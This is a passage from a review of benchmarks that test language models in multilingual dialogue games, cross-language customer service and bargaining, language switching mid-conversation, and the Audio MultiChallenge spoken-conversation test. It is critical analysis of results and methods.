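The broadest evidence comes from Hakimov and colleagues, who tested nine models on 14 dialogue games in 30 languages: the 24 official EU languages plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. Each model played 400 episodes per language (380 in Chinese), for a total of about 108,000 across all models.

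In Taboo, one of the simpler games, one copy of a model describes a word without using certain related words, and another copy tries to guess it. In an invented round, the word is "honey" and the forbidden words are "bee", "sweet" and "sugar". The describer writes that it is a sticky golden food that people spread on toast. A program called the game master checks that the clue follows the rules and passes it on. The guesser tries "jam". The describer then rules out jam by adding that insects make the food, and the guesser gets it right. In the Irish version, the rules, clues and guesses are all in Irish.

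In other games, players negotiate over objects, navigate a map from text descriptions, or track which facts the other player already knows. None of these games needs a reference answer or an LLM judge, because the game master can check whether the players have reached the goal.

The overall score multiplies two numbers:

score = share of episodes completed × average quality of the completed episodes

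An episode counts as completed if the program never aborts it because of an invalid reply. In English, GPT-5.4 completed 98.1% of its episodes with an average quality of 93.6, so its score is 0.981 × 93.6 = 91.8. Because the score multiplies completion rate by quality, it drops more than either one when a model does worse on both. Gemma-4-26B's completion rate was 30% lower in Irish than in English and its quality was 52% lower, but its score was 67% lower.

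| Model | Average over 30 languages | English | Irish | Maltese | Best language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.8 | 91.8 | 84.9 | 92.0 | Italian, 93.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 75.6 | German, 85.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.6 | 65.6 | 40.5 | 45.4 | Chinese, 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.5 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 64.3 | German, 70.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 53.0 | 68.2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | Chinese, 68.4 |
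| Gemma-4-26B | 50.3 | 50.6 | 16.9 | 34.2 | Bulgarian, 60.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9 | 55.6 | 32.4 | 40.1 | Chinese, 61.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.5 | 54.6 | 19.3 | 12.3 | English, 54.6 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 16.0 | 21.4 | 6.9 | 2.3 | Russian, 23.0 |

The two closed commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, beat all seven open-weight models in every official EU language. The open-weight models average 54 in English, 33 in Maltese and 26 in Irish. But GPT-5.4 scores as well in Maltese as in English, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores only half a point lower in Maltese, so the other open-weight models' low Maltese scores do not mean that the language is inherently too hard. Model size does not explain the ranking either, since Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion parameters, averages less than Gemma-4-26B, with 26 billion.

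Eight of the nine models score best in a language other than English. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6, both developed in China, score best in Chinese, although GPT-5.4 beats GLM-5.2 in Chinese by 20 points. Chinese scores are two to six points too high for a fair comparison, because the Chinese set leaves out Wordle, a five-letter word game that every model finds hard. This alone could explain why Nemotron-3-Ultra scores slightly higher in Chinese than in English.

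Some of the other advantages come from surprisingly low English scores on individual games. In the Reference Game, where one player describes an item so that the other can pick it out, Gemma-4-26B scored 17 in English and 97 in German. In the Image Game, where one player tells the other how to redraw a grid, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45 in English and 95 in German. It seems unlikely that Claude understands German instructions so much better than English ones.

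### Failures of a single game

Other odd scores suggest faults in the localised games. In Clean Up, two players work together to move objects into the right places. GPT-5.4 scores 99 or 100 in 28 languages but only 5 in both Spanish and Portuguese, and no other model scores above 3 in either. Hakimov and colleagues attribute near-zero completion in a few combinations of game and language to the rules for reading replies, not to the models' ability.

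Clean Up alone visibly affects the overall results. GPT-5.4 scores 85.2 in Spanish, 6.6 points below its English score. If it had scored 100 at Clean Up in Spanish, as it does in English, its overall Spanish score would be about 92, which would close the gap. Spanish is also Claude Opus 4.8's weakest EU language, and Claude scores 1 at Clean Up in Spanish and 99 in English.

GPT-5.4's lowest overall score, 74.1 in Romanian, has a similar explanation. It completed only 82% of its Romanian games, though the quality of those was high. In Hot Air Balloon, where the players agree on what to throw overboard, it scored 7 in Romanian and 100 in English. No model scored above 47 on this game in Romanian.

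The Irish results are harder to dismiss as an artefact of this kind, because the open-weight models are weak across many Irish games, including some that Claude Opus 4.8 plays almost perfectly. In Taboo, for example, Claude scores 85 in Irish, while GLM-5.2 scores 30 in Irish and 92 in English. Since Claude does well in these games, the Irish material must be playable, even if the translation makes it harder than it should be.

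### Web text and cost

Open-weight models tend to score higher in languages with more text available online. The web collections that Hakimov and colleagues examined contain about 35 trillion words of English, but fewer than two billion each of Irish and Maltese. Across the 30 languages, the rank correlation between the amount of text and performance is 0.72 for open-weight models (1 would mean identical rankings) and close to zero for the commercial models.

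The commercial results suggest that developers can reach high scores in a small language even without much public web text in that language. The two companies may have better private data, more training on translated or synthetic text, or models that transfer skills more easily between languages. The test can't show which of these factors explain the scores.

Serbian scores 1.3 points higher than Spanish on a seventieth of the text, and Croatian scores 2.4 points higher than Portuguese on a tenth. Hakimov and colleagues take this as evidence that the amount of text isn't decisive, but Clean Up fails for every model in Spanish and Portuguese, and only in those two languages. The models average about 51 at Clean Up in Serbian and 53 in Croatian, so the failure probably lowers the Spanish and Portuguese scores by at least three points each, which is enough to reverse both comparisons.

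Hakimov and colleagues also compared models' scores in each language with the language's economic importance, which they estimated from the GDP of the countries where it is official and the share of people there who speak it. Open-weight models tend to score higher in languages of greater economic importance, though the correlation is statistically significant for only two of the seven. The commercial models show no such tendency.

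Across all models and languages other than English, the median language costs 31% more to run than English and scores 10% lower. The cost is higher partly because companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that models read and write. An English word takes about 1.4 tokens on average, compared with about 3 for a Maltese word.

But the number of tokens per word can't fully explain the differences in cost. Playing all the games with GPT-5.4 cost about $25 in English, $33 in Maltese and $54 in Irish, although Maltese is among the languages with the most tokens per word. The cost also depends on how much a model writes and how long its games last. For the median model, playing in Irish cost 2.2 times as much as playing in English, and the score was 58% of the English score.

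A model that breaks the rules early uses fewer tokens, so a low cost can be a result of failure. Gemma-4-26B appears to offer its best value in Portuguese and Spanish, with almost twice as many points per dollar as in English. However, it failed at Clean Up in these languages, which may have lowered its cost because Clean Up is one of the two games with the longest replies.

### How far the games can be trusted

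Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once, with randomness in the models' output, so small differences could be due to chance. If a model succeeds about half the time, chance can move its success rate over 400 episodes up or down by about five percentage points. Individual games have as few as 10 episodes.

GPT-5.2 translated the games, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked and corrected the translations. Native speakers then checked the German, Russian, Chinese, Turkish, Greek and Hungarian versions, but not the Irish or Maltese ones, where the gaps are largest. Neither translation model was tested, but both come from the same companies as the two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. The leading models might find the translations easier to follow for that reason, though this is unlikely to account for leads of 30 points or more.

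The games also have no single-message version, so all these differences are level gaps. A model might fail at Taboo in Irish because it loses track of earlier clues or because it doesn't know enough Irish words to give a good one.

MUG-Eval, a 2025 test of eight models in 30 languages, has the same limitation. It turns existing benchmarks into conversations in which two copies of a model hold different information and must exchange it in the chosen language. The score is the success rate, so the test needs no judge that can read the language, which makes it practical for languages with few other tests.

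### Customer service with English instructions

A company with customers in several countries may write its procedures only in English. *TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can apply English procedures to a conversation in another language. It uses written conversations between customers and human agents, translated from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish. The procedures contain nested conditions. For example, silver members can return a purchase within six months, but bronze members have 90 days.

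In the first task, the model reads part of a conversation, finds the relevant instruction and chooses the agent's next action. An answer is correct only if both the instruction and the action are right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the six models and five of the seven languages.

| Model | English | French | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3 | 40.4 | 37.7 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
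| Qwen3-14B | 31.2 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.2 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Language had no severe effect on Claude or Qwen in the study by Ghazarian and colleagues, and all three Claude models did slightly better in French than in English. But Llama's already low score fell by more than four-fifths in Hindi, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that language has no severe effect on any of the models.

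The results also give a rough idea of how accuracy changes as a conversation gets longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy in the first third of a conversation was within about one point of its overall accuracy in all seven languages. Some smaller models improved towards the end. In English, Gemma's accuracy rose from 8% in the first third to 41% in the last, presumably because the conversation had by then narrowed down what the agent should do. But the earlier replies were fixed and came from human agents following the procedures, not from the model being tested. The decisions also differ between stages, and the study has no version that states the whole case in one message for comparison.

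In a second task, models judged whether an agent's reply broke the procedure, where guessing would be right half the time. When given the relevant instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 76% of the time in English and 75% in Hindi, while Llama's accuracy fell from 73% in English to 63% in Arabic.

The third task asked models to write the next reply, and its results suggest that a gap between languages doesn't always mean a lack of language skill. Gemma followed the instructions in 90% of its English replies but only about 30% in each of the other languages, while Llama followed them in 14% of its English replies and 58% of its German ones. Ghazarian and colleagues explain that some of the smaller models didn't use the required output format, so many of their replies counted as failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored at least 95% in every language, but it also judged its own replies.

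For large models, translating only the conversation seems to do little harm. Nguyen and colleagues found an 11-point drop on SEATauBench, but they also translated the tool descriptions and company policies. The two tests differ in too many other ways to show that the extra translation caused the larger drop. Still, a company that serves customers in other languages could reasonably start with English procedures and check whether translating them helps.

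### Bargaining in Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi

A model can also behave differently in another language without getting anything wrong. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play 4,320 negotiation games in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi. The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all old by the time of the study.

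In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split 100 units. If the other player accepts, they split the units that way. Otherwise, both get nothing. Players accepted 93% of the time in English, 88% in Hindi, 87% in Punjabi and 84% in Gujarati. The differences from English were statistically significant for Gujarati and Punjabi but not for Hindi. Opening offers were also lower in Punjabi, averaging 38 units compared with 43 in English, and negotiations took longer in all three Indian languages.

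The other two games don't show the same pattern. When the models bargained over the price of an item, they reached agreement slightly more often in the Indian languages, and neither buyers nor sellers got a significantly better deal in any language. When they swapped two kinds of resources, they traded about 19 units in each Indian language and 16 in English.

Sinha and colleagues interpret the extra trading as a sign of richer exploration in cooperative games. The payoffs give little support for this. Each player's payoff is the number of resources it ends up with, and the two average payoffs add up to 60 in every language, so more trading can't have made both players better off by this measure.

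The comparison with English is also imperfect because only the non-English games told each model to "speak and bargain only in" the language in question. Being told to bargain might change how a model negotiates. Sinha and colleagues tried other wordings, including instructions in the target language, and the main differences in the Ultimatum Game remained. This rules out one phrase as the cause, but the comparison would be fairer if the English games also told models to speak and bargain only in English.

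The study has no single-message version either, and most of its measures have no correct value to judge a model against. A low opening offer, for example, may be a mistake or a shrewd move. The clearest loss is in the Ultimatum Game, where both players get nothing whenever one rejects a split.

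## What do models do when the user changes language mid-conversation?

If a user switches from English into another language partway through a conversation, current models usually reply in the new language. If the user switches into English, some models follow and others continue in the earlier language. Switching affects the accuracy of answers much less than it affects the language of the reply, though it does have some effect on accuracy in some models.

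The main evidence comes from Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, who adapted 182 conversations from the English benchmark MultiChallenge. They used 113 inference memory conversations and 69 instruction retention ones, because both kinds depend on something the user said earlier. They translated each conversation into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and gave it to five models in four versions, where X stands for the other language:

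- **All English:** the original conversation.
- **All X:** the translated conversation.
- **EN→X:** everything is in English except the user's last message, which is in X.
- **X→EN:** everything is in X except the user's last message, which is in English.

In one conversation, the user asks for sociological issues with a maximum of four words per theory, and the assistant's list begins with "Class Struggle" and "Systemic Racism". In the EN→X version, the user's last message switches to Spanish and asks about the influence of cultural values. A good reply is in Spanish and still uses at most four words per theory. In the X→EN version, the user sets the limit in Spanish and asks the last question in English.

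A model can reply in the right language but fail the task, or complete the task in the wrong language, so Kim and colleagues measured the two separately. Language fidelity is the share of replies that GPT-4o-mini judges to be in the language of the user's latest message. Task accuracy is the share that GPT-4o judges to meet MultiChallenge's rubric item. The accuracy judge does not check the language, so if the rubric item limits replies to four words, a four-word reply in the wrong language still passes.

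The translations came from Google Translate. Native speakers checked ten conversations each in Spanish and Chinese and found errors such as "grounding techniques" translated as a Spanish phrase for electrical earthing. GPT-4o-mini then compared every translation with the original and corrected 1,047 of 5,840 turns (17.9%). Some of these corrections may have been unnecessary, because the prompt required a word-for-word match. Nobody checked the German or Arabic by hand. Translation errors should have little effect on fidelity, since a badly translated Spanish message is still in Spanish, but they could lower accuracy.

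Even a correct translation can change a task. "Class struggle" is two words in English, three in Spanish (*lucha de clases*) and one in German (*Klassenkampf*), so a four-word limit is stricter in some languages than in others.

### Which language the models reply in

The table gives language fidelity as a percentage, averaged over the four languages.

| Model | EN→X | X→EN |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 95.1 |
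| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1 | 7.7 |
| Command R+ | 89.3 | 0.8 |

When the whole conversation was in one language, every model replied in that language at least 98% of the time, so the low figures don't arise because the models are unable to write the language, least of all English.

Kim and colleagues call GPT-5 "query-following" and Claude and Command R+ "context-anchoring", meaning that they stay in the language of the earlier conversation. The second label doesn't fit well, because when the user switches from English to another language, Claude and Command R+ nearly always switch too.

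In an additional test, Claude followed the user from Chinese into German 64% of the time, but from German into Chinese only 35% of the time. It followed from Spanish into Arabic 81% of the time, but from Arabic into Spanish only 19% of the time. If the remaining replies were in the earlier language, Claude wrote about 65% of its replies in German and 81% in Arabic, whichever language came first. This looks more like a preference for one language in each pair, with English the least preferred, than a tendency to stay in the earlier language. Kim and colleagues also suspect biases towards particular languages, but two pairs are too few to establish a ranking. GPT-5 followed the user at least 96% of the time in all four directions.

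Some models were less likely to follow a switch into English in longer conversations. Gemini's fidelity was 82% in conversations of 3 to 5 turns, 75% at 7 to 9 turns and 61% at 11 or more. DeepSeek's was 55%, 54% and 43%. GPT-5 showed no clear trend, and Claude and Command R+ were too close to zero to fall much. The evidence for DeepSeek is weak because its published p-value, 0.04, matches a calculation that wrongly treats the four translations of a conversation as unrelated. Gemini's 21-point drop is more convincing, although the long conversations also differ from the short ones in content.

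Kim and colleagues added a system prompt (a standing instruction from whoever deploys the model) telling the models to always reply in the language of the user's most recent message, but it made almost no difference. In X→EN, fidelity went from 95.1% to 94.0% for GPT-5, from 7.7% to 7.1% for Claude and from 0.8% to 0.7% for Command R+. Surprisingly, Claude rarely followed this simple instruction, even though it passed about half of the much subtler MultiChallenge items. The experiment used only one wording of the instruction, so it would be worth repeating with others.

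### Does switching make the answers worse?

Kim and colleagues conclude that task accuracy stays stable when the user switches language, but their results support this for only some models. The last column of the table is the average of the two one-language scores minus the average of the two switching scores. Each average includes English and X once as the language of the earlier conversation and once as the language of the last message, so any difference in difficulty between the languages should largely cancel out.

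| Model | All English | All X | EN→X | X→EN | Cost of switching, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 59.2 | 52.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.4 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 49.9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0 | 40.3 | 42.9 | 37.7 | 5 |
| Command R+ | 15.9 | 11.3 | 15.0 | 11.4 | 0 |

Gemini's accuracy is stable. This suggests that the translated conversations are usable, since serious translation errors would probably have lowered its scores too.

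DeepSeek's accuracy falls from 50.0% in English to 37.7% in X→EN, with similar results for all four languages. Most of this drop occurs even without a switch, since DeepSeek scores only 40.3% when the whole conversation is in X. The main problem seems to be conversations in languages other than English, and asking the final question in English doesn't raise its accuracy.

GPT-5 has the opposite pattern. It does as well in the other languages as in English, but its accuracy falls by about 6 points when the last message switches to English. The drop ranges from 3 to 8 points across the four languages. Three runs of the Spanish-to-English version averaged 50.2%, against 57.7% for the all-Spanish version, so a single unlucky run can't explain the drop.

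The test is too small to rule out moderate effects. In those three runs, the verdicts differed between any two on about 22% of the conversations, even though nothing had changed. With that much random variation, a test of 182 conversations can reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points or more in any one language. The accuracy results have no significance tests, so "stable" should mean only that accuracy doesn't collapse the way fidelity does.

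For a user who needs the answer in English, accuracy has to be considered together with the language of the reply. When the user switches from another language to English (X→EN), Claude's accuracy is 49.9%, but at most 7.7% of its replies are both correct and in English. For GPT-5, at least 47% are both correct and in English.

### Earlier work on language confusion

Replies in the wrong language are an older problem. Machine translation researchers used the term "off-target translation" for cases where a system produced a different language from the one requested. In 2024 Marchisio and colleagues introduced a benchmark for what they called "language confusion" in chat models. Kim and colleagues recount that, on this benchmark, Llama and Mistral models often replied in a language that the user had neither written in nor asked for. The error could affect a whole reply, a sentence or a single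 word.

Later work looked for causes inside the models. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* identifies small groups of neurons that help a model keep track of the intended language. Nearly all of this research used single messages, though Nguyen and colleagues also noticed models using the wrong language in their customer-service conversations in Asian languages. In one setting, the share of the agent's turns in the wrong language rose to about 7% late in the conversation, while the simulated customer's stayed near 1.5%. These wrong-language turns explained little of the variation in task success.

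Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, studied single messages that mix languages, such as an English question containing a few Korean nouns. People expect an English answer to such a question, but GPT-5.1 gave one less than a quarter of the time, and only 9% of the time when the inserted words were Chinese. When English words were inserted into a sentence in another language, it almost always replied in the language of the sentence. GPT-5.1 thus shows the same bias against English that Claude and Command R+ show when users switch languages between turns, even though it is closely related to the model that followed those switches best.

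The remedies had mixed results. Naming the reply language in the message worked almost perfectly for all five models Oh and colleagues tested. A general rule in the system prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on English questions with Korean nouns from 22% to 96%, but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75% to 26%. Further training on about 1,000 examples raised the success rate of another model, OLMo 3.1, on the same kind of question by eight or nine percentage points.

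### Is staying in the earlier language a fault?

Kim and colleagues regard the differences between models as design choices. They suggest that training for consistency may make models stay in the established language, but they have no direct evidence that any developer intended this. Whether staying in that language is a fault depends largely on what users want.

The right language for a reply depends on the task. Oh and colleagues asked six native speakers of English or Korean to judge which language a reply should be in. If someone asks in Korean for a summary of an English text, the summary should be in Korean, but if they ask for edits to the text, the result should stay in English. Always replying in the language of the latest message would get the second case wrong. When the expected language was clear, the annotators rated a reply in the wrong language as at least uncomfortable for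 over 90% of prompts, meaning that they would specify the language in later messages.

Real users switch back and forth between languages. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) observed 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a Creole called Papiamentu or Papiamento. Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. Eighteen students changed language at least once in the first conversation, about university life, and 22 did in the second, about local food and culture. They often moved from English to the Creole and back, but rarely mixed languages within a message. Bush and colleagues argue that a chatbot should identify the language of each new message instead of fixing one at the start.

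The study supports this only indirectly. Its chatbot always followed the user's language, so the study can't show that the students would have disliked a chatbot that didn't. The chatbot also opened every conversation in English, which probably encouraged more English. The sample is small, and 22 of the 64 people who began the study did not finish it. The share of messages in the Creole or Spanish rose from 15% in the first conversation to 24% in the second, but the change was not statistically significant in the full sample.

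Geckt, Fricke and Wintner (2025) varied how a GPT-4 chatbot chose its language in *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs*. They recruited about 50 Spanish–English bilinguals for each of five strategies, and each participant gave or followed directions on a map with the chatbot. Neither replying in the user's language nor always replying in the other language made a significant difference to enjoyment. Only random switching did worse than leaving the chatbot's behaviour unchanged. It lowered enjoyment from 84 to 70 out of 100, and participants found communication harder. For fluent bilinguals, predictability may matter more than matching the user's language. If so, DeepSeek, which follows a switch into English about half the time, could be more annoying than Claude, which almost never does. Matching would presumably matter more to a user who reads one of the languages poorly.

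Other studies cover user preferences rather than model behaviour, and find that people like chatbots that use both of their languages. In *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?* (Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues, 2020), 91 people in India compared an English-only chatbot with one that mixed Hindi and English within its messages. The chatbots that mixed languages averaged 5.28 for conversational ability, against 4.46 for the English-only one. Kim and colleagues cite this study as evidence that users prefer a chatbot that reciprocates their language choices, but the support is weak. Among users who mixed languages themselves, the version that adapted to the user scored slightly lower for human-likeness than the one that always mixed, though its ratings varied less. *Can code-switching improve the user experience with a dialogue system app* (2026) reports that people whose first language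 is Choctaw, an Indigenous American language, were more receptive to a system that used both Choctaw and English than to one that used only English.

Users may also switch for reasons that a model can't detect. Zhu and Zhao interviewed ten people for *What is Jiaozi*. One sometimes starts in Portuguese and changes to English when he finds he can express himself better in it. Another avoids mixing English and Chinese because the chatbot might reply in Chinese when he doesn't want it to. Zhu and Zhao propose letting users set the reply language. In other settings, it may be right for the model to ignore the switch. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Learners Code-Switch*, study Koreans who practise speaking English with a language model. A tutor in that setting could reasonably continue in English when a learner falls back on Korean.

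Replying in the language of the latest message is probably the best default for ordinary chat, with exceptions for tasks such as editing and language practice. Staying in the earlier language can also be defensible, but only if the user or the company deploying the model can change that behavior. It is a fault when a model replies in another language despite an explicit instruction to follow the user's.

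## What does a spoken conversation test that a written one does not?

A spoken conversation tests whether a model can follow people who correct themselves aloud, and whether it notices what the words don't convey, such as a tone of voice or rain in the background. The main evidence in English comes from *Audio MultiChallenge*, which Gosai, Vuong and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released in December 2025 and published at ACL 2026, a language-technology conference. The best model at the time passed 54.65% of the test conversations. Much of the difficulty remains when models read a transcript instead of listening, so the sound is only part of the problem.

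### What speech adds, and two ways to process it

Speakers can't delete a mistake before the listener hears it, the way they could in a typed message. When someone says "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six", the listener has to drop the four and keep the six. Speakers also hesitate, trail off and turn away to talk to someone else in the room.

Speech also takes up far more of a model's input than text does. If a model cuts sound into 25 pieces per second, a minute of talk becomes 1,500 pieces. The same minute might contain 150 words, or about 210 text tokens. Rates vary between models, but pauses take up space in all of them unless something removes the silence first.

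A voice assistant can process the order for yuccas in two ways. A cascade works in three separate steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text.
2. A text model reads the transcript and writes a reply.
3. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

The transcript omits the speaker's tone, so the text model must rely on the words alone. It can easily infer that six replaces four if the recogniser keeps "hmm no", but has to guess if the recogniser shortens the sentence to "four yuccas, six".

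An end-to-end model skips the transcript:

1. An encoder turns short slices of the recording into numbers that represent how they sound.
2. The language model takes in these numbers directly, along with any text in the conversation.
3. It produces text, speech or both.

This keeps the hesitation and the tone, but the model has to make out the words and reason about them at the same time. It may also ignore the extra information.

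### How the benchmark works

*Audio MultiChallenge* contains 452 conversations with 47 speakers, about 15 hours of user speech. Three of its four categories come from MultiChallenge: inference memory (132 conversations), instruction retention (120) and self-coherence (83). The fourth, Voice Editing (117), covers corrections within a sentence and changes to something the user said in an earlier turn. The paper's dataset summary swaps the counts for self-coherence and Voice Editing, but its percentages are only possible with the counts given here. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's 40.96% in self-coherence is 34 out of 83. Scale AI's leaderboard page, *AudioMultiChallenge*, also gives 83 and 117.

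Gosai and colleagues first had language models plan conversations meant to make a speech model fail. People then talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro, using these plans as loose guidance in about 65% of attempts and improvising the wording. Each conversation lasted three to eight turns and ended when the model failed in the assigned category. The person then wrote a rubric for what the last reply should have contained.

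The test uses a fixed history, with the user's turns as audio and the assistant's earlier replies as text. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, grades the text of the tested model's answer on each rubric item. The 1,712 items average almost four per conversation, and the model passes a conversation only if its answer meets all of that conversation's items. The judge agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect).

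The pass rates are low partly by design, because each conversation ends at a point where one of two strong models had already failed. Like MultiChallenge, the test has no single-message version.

Gosai and colleagues tested 14 models in 20 configurations, which differ in whether the model reasons before answering and whether it replies in text or speech. The table gives pass rates in percent for five models that replied in text and the average over all 20 configurations.

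| Model | Overall | Inference memory | Instruction retention | Self-coherence | Voice Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54.7 | 57.6 | 65.8 | 41.0 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.0 | 30.3 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 43.6 |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 26.3 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 25.4 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 31.3 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 15.5 | 14.4 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 1.7 |
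| Average of all 20 | 22.7 | 21.6 | 25.1 | 27.5 | 18.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro passed 54.7% of conversations but met an average of 82.5% of the rubric items per conversation. Models that wrote longer replies also tended to meet more items. Gosai and colleagues read the Gemini replies and found no sign that padding explained their lead, though long replies are more of a nuisance to listen to than to read.

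### Voice Editing

Voice Editing is the hardest category on average, mainly because several small models fail almost all of it. But it is Voxtral's best category, and Gemini 3 Pro does better in it than in self-coherence.

In one Voice Editing conversation, a woman plans a boat trip to a resort in the Caribbean. She says she and her husband will leave home on Thursday the 13th, then changes this to Wednesday the 12th because she doesn't like the number 13. They will arrive on the 14th and stay until the 28th. In the next turn she asks about a different resort, in Saint Vincent.

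Her last message changes the plan again. She has remembered Thanksgiving, so they will leave the resort on the Monday before it. She breaks off to say something to her husband. Then she drops Saint Vincent because it is too far by boat, goes back to the idea of the resort the assistant mentioned earlier, and asks for all the dates.

The reply has to meet two rubric items. The first is check-in on Friday, November 14, at Emerald Bay in the Bahamas. The second is checkout on Monday, November 24, because Thanksgiving falls on the 27th if the 13th is a Thursday. All five models in the published example failed. GPT-4o Audio Preview met the first item but gave November 20 as the checkout date, and the other four met neither.

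The models failed at matching weekdays to dates, which has little to do with hearing. All five returned to the right resort, and those that mentioned the departure from home had the corrected date. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT Realtime, OpenAI's model for live speech, put check-in on Thursday the 14th and checkout on Monday the 25th, which match the 2024 calendar. GPT-4o Audio Preview and Voxtral gave "Monday, November 20", which matches 2023. The models may have relied on a calendar from their training data instead of counting from the weekday she gave them. A typed version of the same conversation could well have produced the same mistakes.

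The wider results fit this reading for the stronger models. Gosai and colleagues sorted the Voice Editing rubric items by whether they concerned a detail the user had changed. Some of the stronger models did about as well on changed details as on unchanged ones. The hard part for these models may be combining everything at the end.

In Voice Editing, each user message arrives as a complete recording, so the model receives the correction before it starts to answer. This is less demanding than overwriting a first understanding in real time, which is how Siegel describes the test in Scale AI's announcement of the benchmark. In a live call, a model might start replying too early, which is a separate problem with its own tests.

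### Remembering a sound

In 42 of the inference memory conversations, the model needs a detail that is only in the sound. One user comes back from the drugstore with deodorant, bug spray and "one of these cool things", while something buzzes in the background. Three turns later, he is getting ready for bed at a cabin and asks how to use the cool thing. The reply should identify a vibrating device, such as an electric toothbrush or razor. Gemini 3 Pro recognised a toothbrush from the buzzing. GPT Realtime and GPT-4o Audio Preview suggested a face mist, Voxtral suggested a skincare product, and Qwen3 Omni suggested the bug spray.

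On average, the share of rubric items that models met was 36.5% lower in these conversations than in those where the detail was spoken. Gosai and colleagues call this a memory task, but they found that models failed even when the recordings were short, and that scores had no clear trend with length. They suspect that models often don't recognise the sound at all. A simple control would be to ask about the sound immediately after it occurs. If a model can't name it even then, its failure later in the conversation isn't evidence of poor memory.

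### Number of turns and minutes of speech

Gosai and colleagues found that scores stayed roughly level as conversations went from three turns to eight. When they measured length by how long the user had spoken, self-coherence fell from 33.3% in conversations with up to a minute of user speech to 20.0% in those with three to five minutes. It was 13.3% beyond five minutes, but only three conversations were that long.

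A self-coherence task about a hiking trip shows why consistency can get harder as a conversation goes on. The assistant recommends 3,000 to 3,500 calories a day and lists suitable food. The user removes breakfast, and later swaps trail mix, energy bars and jerky for fruit, bread and cheese. A consistent reply needs larger portions to reach the original target. Gemini 3 Pro increased the portions, while GPT Realtime produced a list with about 2,300 to 2,500 calories. Qwen3 Omni's reply stated that its list reached the target, but the figures it gave added up to only about 1,700.

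Longer recordings tend to contain more of these changes, so the 13-point fall may reflect the content as much as the amount of audio. Gosai and colleagues also gave models transcripts of the conversations, but they don't report those scores by length. If self-coherence fell just as much with transcripts, long audio would not be the cause.

Instruction retention did not get worse with more speech, and sometimes improved. The assistant's earlier replies in the history probably help, because reviewers had checked them and they already follow the user's rules. A model can copy their pattern even if it has lost track of the original instruction.

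As in MultiChallenge, the fixed history may also hide the effect of the number of turns. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking a rule at each turn and, once it has broken the rule, repeats the mistake at every later turn. With its own replies in the history, it would follow the rule 73% of the time at the third turn but only 43% at the eighth. With a prewritten history in which every reply obeys the rule, it would score 90% at both turns.

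The collection method could also flatten the trend. Contributors ended each conversation as soon as the model failed, so the last turn is one that a strong model got wrong, whether it is the third or the eighth. Because the last question is difficult at every length, the set is poorly suited to testing whether difficulty grows with length.

Letting models write their own earlier replies would avoid the first problem. Gosai and colleagues describe an earlier speech test, *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), that plays recorded user messages one at a time while the model answers each. Its dialogues are scripted and have only two or three turns. But a recorded message may not fit what the model has just said. If the boat trip's assistant had started by recommending Grenada, "the resort that you mentioned earlier" would no longer mean Emerald Bay. A simulated user that can adapt, as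 in the sharded tests on text, would solve this, but it would have to hesitate and correct itself like a real speaker.

### Human and synthetic voices

Many speech tests use synthetic voices because recording people is expensive. To see whether the substitution matters, Gosai and colleagues made synthetic versions of 385 of their conversations, leaving out those that depend on background sounds, tone or interruptions. The speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 transcribed the users' recordings, and an OpenAI speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud.

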